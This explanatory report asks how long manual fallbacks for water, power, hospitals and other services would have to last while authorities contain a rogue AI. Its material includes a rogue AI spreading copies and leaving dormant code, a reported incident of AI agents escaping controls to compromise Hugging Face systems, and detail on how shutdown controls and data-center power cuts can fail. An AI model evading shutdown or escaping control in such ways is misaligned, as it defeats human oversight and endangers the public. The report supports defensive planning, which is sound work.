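# Manual Fallbacks Against a Rogue AI: Must They Hold Indefinitely or Only Until It Is Shut Down?

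## What manual fallbacks are for, and where the two sides disagree

A manual fallback is a way of running an essential service by hand, or with simple equipment not connected to any network, when its operators can't use or no longer trust its digital controls. Utilities keep fallbacks for storms, breakdowns and hackers. Some researchers now also count them among the defenses against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against human interests. The broader term analog resilience refers to a society's ability to keep essential services going through manual fallbacks.

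The two sides disagree about how long the fallbacks would have to last. One side holds that they need only work until someone cuts the power or network connections to the AI's computers. The other argues that an AI that had spread widely or planted code in advance would survive such a shutdown, and that people without their usual communications would be slow to carry it out. A fallback built to last a few days could then run out while the AI was still a threat.

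One Monday morning in late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped working. According to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, crews took the plant offline, and the city drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by falling back on manual control of the pump. The cause was a cyberattack that struck water systems in at least seven states, and Iranian hackers, rather than an AI, were suspected.

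ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* gives a slightly different account, in which the crew isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the town's tower usually holds about two days' supply. Stored water and hand control keep a service running through the emergency, and a known-good backup (an offline copy of software and settings that someone has verified as untampered) lets the crew stop running it by hand.

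Other places waited longer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that the attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out, and that the attacks led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". Officials in Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations and switched to manual mode. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the damage at each site depended partly on whether the operator could make that switch.

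### Losing the network and losing the power

The attackers had reached the utilities' operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. In American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*, a scholar of cyber conflict compares the controllers to a household thermostat. Each one reads sensors for water pressure, chemistry or tank level and operates pumps and valves in response. It also reports to a central system, where staff watch dashboards and send commands back by wire, radio, cellular link or internet.

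In a manual fallback, a person operates the equipment on site in place of the controller. This takes staff, and a water system can stretch over many square miles. Many utilities have small staffs and rely on remote connections to monitor distant pumps and tanks.

In isolated mode, a service still has electricity but has cut its outside network connections. Australian guidance, *CI Fortify* (2025), encourages operators to be able to separate vital operational technology (OT) from the internet and other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA advises planning for weeks to months of isolation, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. It also wants operators to assume that intruders may already have some access to their OT, and to practice manual processes in case isolation fails. A utility can keep its local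 controllers running during isolation if it trusts them, but otherwise it has to send out crews.

In blackout mode the service has no grid electricity and runs on batteries, generators or muscle power. This is much harder, because an electric pump still needs current even if a worker can start it by hand, as in Braham.

The difference matters because the measures that might stop an AI would push ordinary services into one mode or the other. A network shutdown would isolate utilities, and a regional power cut would leave them without electricity.

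Whether a fallback is good enough depends on two lengths of time. Endurance is how long it can keep a service above the minimum people need. Required holding time is how long it must do so, from the switch to manual operation until operators can safely use the normal controls again. In Braham, the tower alone provided about two days of endurance, and the required holding time was about two hours.

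The second clock stops when the crew can trust the pump controller, not when the attacker goes quiet or someone switches off the attacker's computers. Much of the disagreement is about the time between those moments.

### Why an AI looks easier to stop than a human enemy

Human intruders live outside the networks they break into. US security officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a China-linked group that has hidden inside American critical infrastructure. If every American utility took its networks offline, the group would lose its access, but its members would be unharmed and free to try again.

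An AI depends on compute, meaning chips and the machines that hold them, and compute needs electricity and cooling. The AI also needs a network to act at a distance. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls these survival dependencies and proposes to contain a rogue AI by attacking them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, doubt that an off switch is enough, but grant that an off switch is often practical and effective when a model runs on known infrastructure.

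The comparison also favors the AI in some ways. Unlike a hacker, it can be copied to any machine able to run it. An army can usually cut off a besieged city's supplies without losing its own, but the AI may share power lines and cables with hospitals and waterworks, so people cannot always cut off the AI without cutting them off too.

### The buy-time argument

The case for a short fallback rests on that physical dependence. Reconstructed from published plans for shutting down AI systems, it has four premises:

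1. People can run essential services by hand for a while.
2. The AI depends on compute that people can find and reach.
3. People can cut the power or the networks serving that compute before the fallback gives out.
4. The cut ends the threat, so that operators can return to their normal controls.

If all four are true, a fallback only has to last until the AI is shut down. Money would be better spent making a few weeks of manual operation dependable than preparing to live without digital controls permanently.

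Gruetzemacher comes closest to this position, arguing for making society resilient to the harm that containment itself would cause. Leaders are more likely to order an infrastructure shutdown when it is needed if they expect the harm to be manageable. An earlier LessWrong post, *Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI*, applies similar reasoning to services that depend on AI. It proposes that regulators require AI providers to keep safer, weaker models ready, much as hospitals must keep backup power, so that shutting down a dangerous system does not disrupt everything that relied on it.

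This gives fallbacks a second use that is not in the premises. Besides covering the time before the shutdown, they make the shutdown less frightening to order, so it may happen sooner. It is easier to decide to disconnect a town with two days of water in its tower than a town with none. But Gruetzemacher does not accept premise 4, and so does not fully hold the buy-time view.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) support premise 2 on the condition that the AI runs only in data centers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI. Shutting down an AI confined to data centers, they write, is "relatively technically straightforward". This describes only the technical difficulty, so it remains open whether anyone would order the shutdown in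 time.

### Which premise each objection denies

Sienicki and Sienicki say that a simple off-switch argument assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These assumptions correspond roughly to premises 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the assumptions can hold, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested shutdown procedures. Premise 4 is a further requirement, which they approach separately by distinguishing between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to.

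**Distributed copies, against premise 2.** Barnett and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which many copies of an AI run on consumer hardware or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and they do not know whether anyone could shut down such a system. They suggest research into approaches that include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also affect the waterworks. So if premise 2 fails, trying to shut the AI down in these ways may move the public from isolated mode into blackout mode, where fallbacks are weakest.

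A looser version of this objection is common in the press. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, there is no single plug to pull because very strong AI systems run across multiple computers. That is correct, but a model that needs a hall full of chips working together still depends on one building's power supply. Shutdown becomes much harder when separate copies can each run on their own somewhere else. Sienicki and Sienicki write that stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or people can interrupt them as well. The dispute therefore depends in large part on how much hardware a capable copy needs.

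**Slow coordination counts against premise 3.** Someone has to notice the danger, work out what it is, decide what to do and act. These steps can overlap, and automatic limits can trip before anyone understands the problem. Companies are trying to shorten the sequence internally. Axios reports that OpenAI rebuilt its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff who receive an alert must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

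That is a fast procedure for one company with working phones and control over its own machines. We can learn little from it about a shutdown that many governments and grid operators must carry out together during an attack on communications. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a society may keep its equipment and expertise and still lose the ability to get them where they are needed. Safeguards that look separate can also fail together if they rely on the same communications. For example, a network failure that forces a water crew to operate its valves by hand may also leave the official who could order the shutdown unable to reach anyone.

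Reluctance adds to the delay. An organization can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still hesitate because it has no workable alternative to the services the system provides. Good fallbacks shorten only this part of the delay, not the time it takes officials to notice the attack.

**Pre-positioned code** counts against premise 4. Pre-positioning means placing access, code or copies in systems for use in a later attack. Human intruders such as Volt Typhoon already do this and can stay hidden for years. A rogue AI could leave behind a dormant copy of itself, which might start again once power and networks return. This is why Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from acting or spreading, from neutralization, which removes it or leaves it unable to restart. A rogue AI could also leave ordinary malicious code in a pump or breaker controller, which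 needs no AI to run it and could do damage after every copy of the AI was gone.

In both cases, manual operation has to last beyond the shutdown. A crew would have to keep working by hand until someone had checked or rebuilt the controllers, and perhaps searched the wider network too. In Braham that work took minutes or hours, because one small plant had a backup ready and the rest of the country was functioning. A nation trying to rebuild all its controllers at once would be short of technicians and spare parts, and less sure it could trust its backups.

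One objection to premise 1 is that fallbacks may fail along with everything else. Few people deny that essential services can run by hand for some time, but some doubt that they could do so under the conditions that the attack and the shutdown would create. Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that determine whether people can intervene at all: the ability to locate the dangerous process, to observe it, to act with authority and to isolate its parts, how far important functions depend on it, and independent fallback capacity. They write the six as inputs to a function but give it no form and no numbers, so it serves as a checklist rather than a measurement. Their test for a fallback is still useful. It must be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover. For example, a generator fails this test if its fuel supplier takes orders only over the internet.

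Manual fallbacks must hold indefinitely only if people can never reach enough of the AI's compute to contain it, or can never establish that it is safe to reconnect. The other two objections don't imply an indefinite requirement. Slow coordination means that fallbacks must hold for longer, but still for a finite time, provided that the shutdown eventually happens. A fallback with low endurance needs more fuel, staff or stored water.

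Gruetzemacher considers leaving containment in place indefinitely, as a costly but certain way to keep a rogue AI neutralized. In his example, power has been restored but the networks, including consumer devices, stay disconnected, so any manual fallback that had to last indefinitely would have electricity to work with.

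## How long essential services can run by hand

The buy-time argument depends on people being able to run essential services by hand for a while. Past emergencies only partly show how long they can do so, because in nearly all of them engineers repaired the controls before the fallback failed. A city that ran its pumps by hand for two days could perhaps have managed twenty. Most recorded cases are also from isolated mode, with the grid still supplying electricity. Services can't run as long in blackout mode, but the limit is easier to estimate because a battery or a water tower holds a known amount.

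### Electricity

A power distribution company, which carries electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses, normally opens and closes its breakers from a control room. To do this by hand, it sends engineers to operate the breakers at the substations.

Three Ukrainian power companies had to operate by hand on December 23, 2015, after intruders took over their control systems. Operators at one company saw their cursors move by themselves to open the breakers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the attack opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers out. They restored power within six hours, although the intruders had also disrupted their phones.

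The remote controls took much longer to restore. The intruders had overwritten the built-in software of the converters that connect the control rooms to the substation equipment, which ruined the converters. More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations by hand. Customers still had electricity, but a company without remote controls has to send someone to the substation whenever it needs to open or close a breaker.

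This is good evidence that a local power network can run by hand for months in isolated mode, but weaker evidence about a national emergency. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by a security training institute and the North American power industry's warning network, rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The attack reached only local distribution, so power stations and the high-voltage grid kept working. No second attack cut the power while the crews were switching by hand.

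SANS and E-ISAC note that the Ukrainian companies' automation made them attractive targets, since intruders could open many breakers remotely. Old-fashioned equipment therefore probably doesn't explain how the companies coped. SANS and E-ISAC see nothing specific to Ukraine in the method of attack, though they allow that its effects could differ elsewhere.

Running a national grid by hand would be harder than switching local breakers, because generation has to match demand at every moment. Generators adjust to small changes automatically, but dispatchers who had lost their data links would have to arrange larger changes with power stations by phone or radio.

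For a grid company, blackout mode means that the grid has lost power. Substations have batteries to run their breakers, protective equipment and radios, typically for hours rather than days. Once the batteries run out, engineers need portable power before they can safely reconnect a site, so a long blackout is harder to end than a short one.

### Water and sewage

Water crews working by hand read tank levels and pressures on site, start and stop pumps at local panels, and set chemical doses. This worked well in July 2026. Attackers targeted more than 30 Minnesota water systems over two days, but most of the affected utilities never went offline, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Strike Minnesota Water Utilities, One Plant Briefly Offline*.

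Plymouth, with about 80,000 residents, is a more demanding test than Braham. It was attacked on a Sunday and Monday and had restored communications with its equipment by Tuesday afternoon. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that crews kept the system running in the meantime, with no effect on water levels or quality. A medium-sized city with electricity can therefore supply its normal amount of water by hand for at least a day or so.

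The attackers posed little challenge. McLaughlin reports that they went after devices exposed to the open internet without extra protection, such as those still using factory passwords. State technicians and federal agencies were available to help, and tens of thousands of other American water systems were working normally. We therefore can't tell from this incident how a city would manage in its third week of manual operation, or against an attacker who kept returning.

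Without deliveries, treatment chemicals would eventually run out. The design standards that Minnesota shares with several neighboring states call for space to store at least 30 days' supply, but a utility might have less than that on hand when an emergency began.

In blackout mode the pumps stop unless the utility has generators. Braham's two-day supply would last about eight days if residents cut their use to a quarter of normal, as long as no water main burst and no one had to fight a large fire. Sewage is likely to cause trouble sooner, because the lift stations that pump it uphill from low-lying areas can overflow within hours of losing power, depending on their size and how much people flush.

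Water is also difficult to ration between customers. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that energy utilities can choose to supply one customer over another when supply is short, but water systems are not designed to work that way, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A water utility with falling pressure may have no easy way to keep a hospital supplied by cutting off a shopping mall, as a power company might.

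### Hospitals

A hospital's manual fallback is mostly paperwork. Doctors and nurses write records and drug orders by hand, and runners carry test requests to the laboratory and bring back results. Much bedside equipment can work without the network, so patients already on the wards can still receive most of their care. The main loss in isolated mode is that the hospital can treat fewer people.

Ireland's public health service shut down its computer systems on May 14, 2021, after criminals encrypted many of them. Hospitals switched to paper and canceled many outpatient appointments. Restoring nearly all of the software took until September. This suggests that hospitals can work by hand for weeks, and in some departments for months, at reduced capacity. But the criminals provided a decryption key within about a week, and the country's electricity, phones and medical suppliers kept working throughout.

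In blackout mode, a hospital depends on generators, which often supply only part of the building and run only as long as someone can bring fuel. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, has long asked them to plan how they would manage for 96 hours without outside support, but it does not require them to keep four days' worth of every supply.

### Telephones

Telephone companies abandoned manual switchboards decades ago, so nobody can run a modern phone network by hand. The substitutes are two-way radios, satellite phones and messengers, which can carry only a tiny share of normal traffic.

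Isolated mode is also not well suited to a service that exists to connect people. If a phone company cut its links to other networks, its customers might still reach one another, but only if the computers that identify subscribers and set up calls were inside the isolated part.

The limit is clearer in blackout mode, because cell sites and exchanges then depend on batteries and, in some cases, generators. In 2007, after Hurricane Katrina, US regulators adopted a rule requiring eight hours of backup power at cell sites and 24 hours at central exchanges. The rule never took effect, so these figures show what regulators thought reasonable, not what companies installed.

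The other fallbacks work less well when the phones stop, because crews coordinate by phone. In December 2024, the nonprofit research organization MITRE ran an exercise simulating a long cyber conflict, with more than 200 participants from 70 organizations. MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* concludes that organizations often overestimate their backup communications and that voice calls may not hold up through a long outage.

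### Food and payments

Food shops can count stock and write orders on paper, but they usually sell a very large range of goods and restock often, so mistakes and delays add up. After a cyberattack in April 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. Its food halls stayed open, but staff used manual processes to keep stock moving, which left some shelves short and increased waste and transport costs. Shoppers could go to other supermarkets for missing items, but they could not have done so if every chain had been in the same position.

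Refrigeration fails first in blackout mode. According to US food safety advice, a closed household refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about 48. Open refrigerated cabinets in shops probably warm up faster. Canned and dried food lasts much longer, but warehouses and fuel pumps also need electricity, so deliveries may stop well before that food spoils.

When electronic payments fail, people can use cash, written credit or card terminals that store transactions until they reconnect. The terminals need electricity, and someone has to bear the loss if a stored payment later fails. In May 2025, the Dutch central bank advised people to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, which it expected to cover essentials for three days. Cash can circulate for longer if shops spend or redistribute what they take in.

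### Output at Norsk Hydro

Essential services rarely publish how much they produce while working by hand, but Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company, did after a cyberattack on March 19, 2019. It switched to manual operations "as far as possible" the same day, according to *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by 'Extensive Cyber-Attack'* (Meyer, 2019).

The attack did most of its damage to Extruded Solutions, the division that shapes aluminum into parts for carmakers and builders. Two days later the division was working at 50 percent of capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). By March 28, three of its four units were averaging 80 to 85 percent, and the fourth, Building Systems, had reached 40 to 50 percent, up from 20 percent earlier that week (Norsk Hydro, 2019). About two weeks after the attack, the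 three units were averaging 85 percent and Building Systems was at 60 percent, with many workarounds still in use, according to Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant*.

The company's smelters and rolling mills kept producing at close to normal levels, with more manual work. The difference is probably because a smelter does much the same thing every day, while a factory making parts to order needs a steady flow of information about what to make and where to send it. If so, pumping water by hand should be easier to sustain than running a hospital or a food warehouse that way, which fits the cases above.

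These percentages overstate what hand operation alone can achieve, because the company was restoring its computers at the same time and had electricity, outside experts and functioning suppliers. Norsk Hydro later said that the near-normal output in its other divisions depended on "work-intensive workarounds", and that it had worked around the clock with all available staff.

The city government of St. Paul, Minnesota, also recovered slowly. It began taking its systems offline soon after staff noticed suspicious activity on July 25, 2025. More than two weeks later, it was preparing to check devices and reset passwords for 3,500 employees before bringing the systems back, according to CBS News' *St. Paul officials say city systems will start coming online*. The delay shows how long recovery took in one city that the rest of the country could help, but not how well any essential service ran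 by hand.

In the table, "at least" means that a real fallback lasted that long, until the normal system was repaired. The other figures are planning periods or rough estimates.

| Service | Isolated mode | Blackout mode | What runs short first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local power network | Near-normal supply for at least two months (Ukraine, 2015–16) | Hours of substation battery power | Spare parts and crews; then batteries if the grid is dead |
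| Water | Normal supply for at least a day or so (Plymouth, 2026); perhaps 30 days of chemicals | About two days of stored water (Braham) | Crews, then chemicals; stored water in a blackout |
| Sewage | As for water | Hours at a lift station without a generator | Crews; pumping power in a blackout |
| Hospitals | Reduced capacity for at least several weeks (Ireland, 2021) | 96 hours (US planning period) | Staff time; generator fuel in a blackout |
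| Telephones | No good figure; depends on which computers are inside the isolated part | 8 hours at cell sites and 24 at exchanges (US rule that never took effect) | Batteries |
| Food | Reduced supply for at least several weeks (Marks & Spencer, 2025) | About 4 hours for refrigerated food and 48 for frozen, in a home | Warehouse labor; refrigeration in a blackout |
| Payments | About three days of household cash (Dutch advice) | The same, without card terminals | Cash |

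### Why fallbacks weaken over time

Batteries run out first, usually within hours, and crews cannot recharge them without another source of power. Stored water and generator fuel last for days. Service can end abruptly when these supplies run out, because a pump works normally until its generator stops.

Staff wear out more gradually. If a Plymouth crew needed half an hour, including driving, to visit each of the two water towers and 14 lift stations where the city found compromised controllers, one round would take an eight-hour shift. Visiting every site once every eight hours would take 21 shifts a week, or more than four crews each working five shifts. A city might find those people for a week by canceling leave and other work, but many utilities have nobody to spare. Cavendish, Vermont, had two water and wastewater operators when NPR visited in 2025.

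MITRE also warns that fewer staff may be available in a long emergency, for personal or contractual reasons. An operator whose own home has no water or heating may reasonably want to be there. MITRE recommends support for key workers' families as well as backup staffing plans.

Shortages of chemicals and spare parts become a problem over weeks. In Ukraine, a shortage of one kind of device could keep a whole substation under manual control. SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to consider how many spares of such equipment they need, and suggest borrowing from other utilities. Borrowing works when only a few companies are in trouble, but if many are, they compete for the same technicians, fuel and chemicals, and their mutual aid agreements may fail.

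Deferred maintenance matters more after months of manual operation. Crews who spend their days opening valves have less time to inspect bearings, clean filters or recalibrate sensors. Equipment that is in good condition when the emergency begins can tolerate this for a while, but once it starts to break down, each repair takes staff away from operating everything else.

Isolated computers also fall behind on security updates. Staff still need to move data in and out, so they use USB drives, which can carry malicious software. The machines that scan those drives may miss updates too. A system can become easier to infect the longer it stays isolated, and it will be more exposed when it reconnects.

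Where software starts the pumps every day, manual skills decline before any emergency, because operators get little practice and those who remember how eventually retire. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because it would cost too much to secure. His staff presumably need no special training to run it by hand. Utilities that have automated more have to practice, and MITRE's main recommendations include training for manual operation.

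### The official planning targets

Australia's three-month isolation target is the most specific. *CI Fortify* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) applies it to critical services, meaning those that people need to survive or that support national security and economic stability. It says operators should put these services first, even if others suffer for a time.

A plant can meet the three-month target with its controllers running, as long as staff trust them. Staff then do by hand only the automated processes that used to cross the boundary, such as exchanging data with a head office. The target is therefore little guide to how long crews could operate every pump themselves if the controllers were compromised.

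In July 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a longer guide with CISA, the FBI and other partners. It recommends a graduated plan, in which an operator cuts connections in stages as the threat grows. The example is a fictional electricity transmission company, which would take five steps:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT.
2. Stop staff on the premises from using remote access to reach it.
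3. Cut all connections between the OT and the company's other systems.
4. Cut the less important connections to other OT networks.
5. Isolate the OT and vital systems completely.

The early steps cause little disruption and remove common routes for intruders. Later ones disrupt the business more, so the company should decide in advance what would trigger each step and keep a paper copy of the plan. The staged approach works best with some warning. An operator that first learns of an attack when its pumps fail might have to take all five steps at once.

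Isolating operational technology can disable functions that operators did not expect to lose, because it often depends on ordinary office systems for logins, backups, security certificates and the correct time. If isolation cuts operators off from the server that checks passwords, they may be locked out of their own controls. Power companies also exchange data with the organizations that schedule and dispatch electricity, and would have to replace those messages with a manual process. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that summarized the US guidance, says vendor support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools may also be unavailable.

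For this reason, the joint guide tells operators to build local replacements for such services and to test isolating all their vital systems at the same time. Testing one system alone may not reveal that it depends on another.

Some services cannot isolate themselves fully. A service that does its core work over the internet would stop if it disconnected. A utility with equipment spread over a large area may have to reach that equipment through a telephone company's lines. The joint guide advises these operators to encrypt the traffic with their own dedicated devices, treat the carrier's network as potentially hostile, and strengthen the boundary around whatever stays connected. These measures protect the messages from tampering, but they do not help if the carrier's network goes down.

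In May 2026, CISA launched the US version, which has a looser target of weeks to months, and the American Hospital Association (2026) has passed the advice on to hospitals. CISA treats isolation for that long as a goal for operators to reach over the next few years, not as a current ability. When it announced the program, it had only begun the first few pilot assessments of individual operators.

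Neither government's guidance gives the number of operators that meet its target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that complete isolation may be hard for operators at first, depending on their networks, business processes and staffing. In the US, *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), from the water industry's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, notes that many water utilities rely on connected systems and outside services that might fail in a crisis.

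Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* cites a US Environmental Protection Agency finding that more than 70 percent of the water systems it inspected did not meet a legal requirement to maintain risk assessments and emergency plans. The inspected systems may not represent the whole country. The finding is also only indirect evidence of preparation, because a utility can have complete paperwork and fail an isolation test, or lack it and pass. Still, probably few utilities without an up-to-date emergency plan could operate in isolation for three months.

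Both governments wrote their targets with state attackers and criminals in mind. The Australian guidance names hacking groups linked to China, Russia and North Korea, including Volt Typhoon, and the American version is about keeping services running during a geopolitical conflict. Neither includes a calculation of how long it would take to stop a rogue AI, so the three-month target might be far longer than a utility would need in that case, or far too short.

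The targets also apply to isolated mode. The joint guide tells operators to keep backup generators, batteries and cooling under the control of their most critical networks, so that intruders in other networks cannot switch them off. It does not specify how many days a service should be able to run without the grid.

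## Cutting power to the AI's computers

To turn off a data center, someone has to find the machines, get authority to stop them, end the AI's jobs in software, cut the grid connection, disable the backup batteries and generators, check that the chips are off, and keep them off. A company stopping its own model in its own building could perhaps do all this within an hour. A government acting against an owner who can't or won't help might need days, and would probably spend most of that time on the search and the legal orders.

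### Finding the machines

A developer normally knows which of its chips are running a model. If a copy has moved to a rented server elsewhere, investigators have to locate it from its online activity. In an appendix on emergency shutdown, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the copy's IP address and recognizing its output with watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's text) and AI-text detectors. The address may lead only to a relay, in which case investigators need records from the company that runs it. The company could find those in hours if it cooperates, but a foreign company might refuse.

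A list of AI chip locations would shorten the search. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of hunting for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a hidden building may be hard to detect. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to check that they stay there. This requires access to the buildings but no new technology, and it would be very hard to start during an attack.

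Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer indicates the chip's distance from that server. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

Barnett and colleagues rate how ready such measures are. A rating of High means there are no technological hurdles, Medium means real-world use would take significant effort, and Low means not even a working prototype exists. The right-hand column matches each measure to the steps of a shutdown.

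| Measure | Readiness | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Finding the machines |
| Inspecting and monitoring data centers | High | Finding the machines; checking that they are off |
| Concentrating AI chips in registered data centers | Medium | Finding the machines |
| Controls at the data center, such as kill switches for chips | High | Stopping the chips |
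| Location tracking built into chips | Low | Finding the machines |
| Usage controls built into chips | Low | Stopping the chips; preventing a restart |
| Monitoring or restricting jobs through software | Low | Stopping the jobs |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low | Reaching copies outside data centers |

The ratings are preliminary estimates from 2025 and cover only the technology. A High rating for shipment tracking means that governments could track shipments with existing tools, not that any government has a complete list. Still, most of the ready measures apply to data centers, which fits the view that an AI confined to them is the easier case.

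The measures in the emergency appendix have no ratings. They include tracing the AI and slowing its spread during the search. For example, cloud and payment companies could require new customers to prove they are human, and governments could urge the public not to cooperate with the AI.

### Getting authority

A data center's owner can switch it off without asking anyone, but a government needs legal authority, and the existing powers were written for other purposes. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union has been able to order a model withdrawn from its market since August 2026. Such an order helps against a company that keeps selling a dangerous model, but it does not stop a copy that the company no longer controls.

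Texas comes closer to having a physical switch. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes a so-called kill switch in a 2025 law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*. The law requires utilities to be able to cut off large new customers during firm load shed, when an electricity shortage forces the grid operator to order involuntary power cuts. The shutoff equipment must be installed before the customer connects.

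Utility Dive puts the threshold for this rule at 75 megawatts, roughly the average use of 60,000 American homes. The rule itself refers to customers connected at transmission voltage, meaning directly to the high-voltage grid.

As a defense against a rogue AI, the law has several gaps:

- It covers only loads connected after December 31, 2025, so data centers that were already connected are exempt.
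- The trigger is a shortage of electricity. An AI attacking another state, or quietly copying itself, would not meet it.
- During a shortage, the grid operator can also tell large customers with enough backup power to either run their generators or reduce demand. A data center that chooses its generators can keep computing.
- Customers who agree in advance to reduce demand for payment get at least 24 hours' notice, which would also give an AI time to move.

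SB 6 therefore provides useful equipment but no authority to use it in this case, unless the AI's attack caused a power shortage. Texas officials may have other emergency powers, but a utility would want to know which one applied before disconnecting a customer worth billions of dollars. A law written for AI emergencies could authorize the use of the same breakers.

### Stopping the jobs in software

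The developer can usually stop an AI fastest. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026.

A running job has to keep sending requests to the company's servers for more output from the model. Once someone has marked the job for termination, the servers reject its next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to remove, comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject requests from all the jobs it covers until it is working again.

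OpenAI also trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In other cases a person may have to decide. OpenAI's staff have up to 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, while the stop itself takes no more than 35 seconds. The company has told members of Congress that it is building an automated shutdown, which could remove that wait.

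Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services use separate shutdown procedures. Control Room's main limit is that it can only refuse requests sent to servers that check with it. A stolen copy of the model on someone else's machine would run without that check, so people would have to stop that machine some other way.

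### Why opening the grid breaker is not enough

A utility's control room can usually open the breaker that feeds a large data center within seconds. If the utility has lost its remote controls, an engineer has to drive to the substation to open it. Either way, the data center will probably keep running after the breaker opens.

On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to their own backup power. Roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid almost at once. The data centers were designed to switch over this way to protect their computers from trouble on the grid.

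If grid power is cut, a data center's backup batteries usually last about five to 15 minutes at full load, long enough for diesel generators to start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Many operators keep 24 to 48 hours' worth and have contracts for more.

Fuel deliveries are a weak point for the AI. A data center using 100 megawatts burns about 7,000 gallons of diesel an hour, roughly one tanker truck's load. Police could stop the trucks without entering the building. However, a rogue AI might not need the whole site. If it shut down nine-tenths of the load, a 48-hour fuel supply could last nearly three weeks.

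On-site power plants are harder to cut off from fuel because their gas arrives by pipeline. In July 2025, health officials in Memphis, Tennessee, gave the AI company xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines totaling 247 megawatts. xAI also applied to run 41 turbines, totaling about 1,200 megawatts, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, plans for a campus of about 1,200 megawatts included some 360 megawatts of gas generation. Someone would have to shut down the turbines or close the gas valve serving the site. Closing a valve farther up the pipeline might also cut off homes and ordinary power stations.

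Some AI sites have much less protection against power cuts. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Atlanta AI data center relies on a dependable grid connection and has no on-site generators or central backup batteries for its AI chips. Training jobs save their progress regularly, so an occasional power cut costs less than a duplicate power system. At such a site, opening the grid breaker should stop the chips almost immediately.

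Before an emergency, the authorities therefore need to know how each site gets its power and where staff can cut it by hand. The best place is usually inside the building, between the backup supply and the computers. Opening the breakers there stops the chips even if the generators are running, except in racks with their own small batteries, which last a few minutes at most. The people doing this must know the electrical layout and be able to get in. They may need keys or cutting tools if the AI controls the electronic door locks.

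Cutting power quickly can also disrupt other electricity users, because suddenly losing several thousand megawatts of data-center load could push voltage and frequency high enough to trip other equipment. Grid operators would prefer to disconnect large sites in stages, which would give an AI at the last site some warning.

### Confirming the stop and preventing a restart

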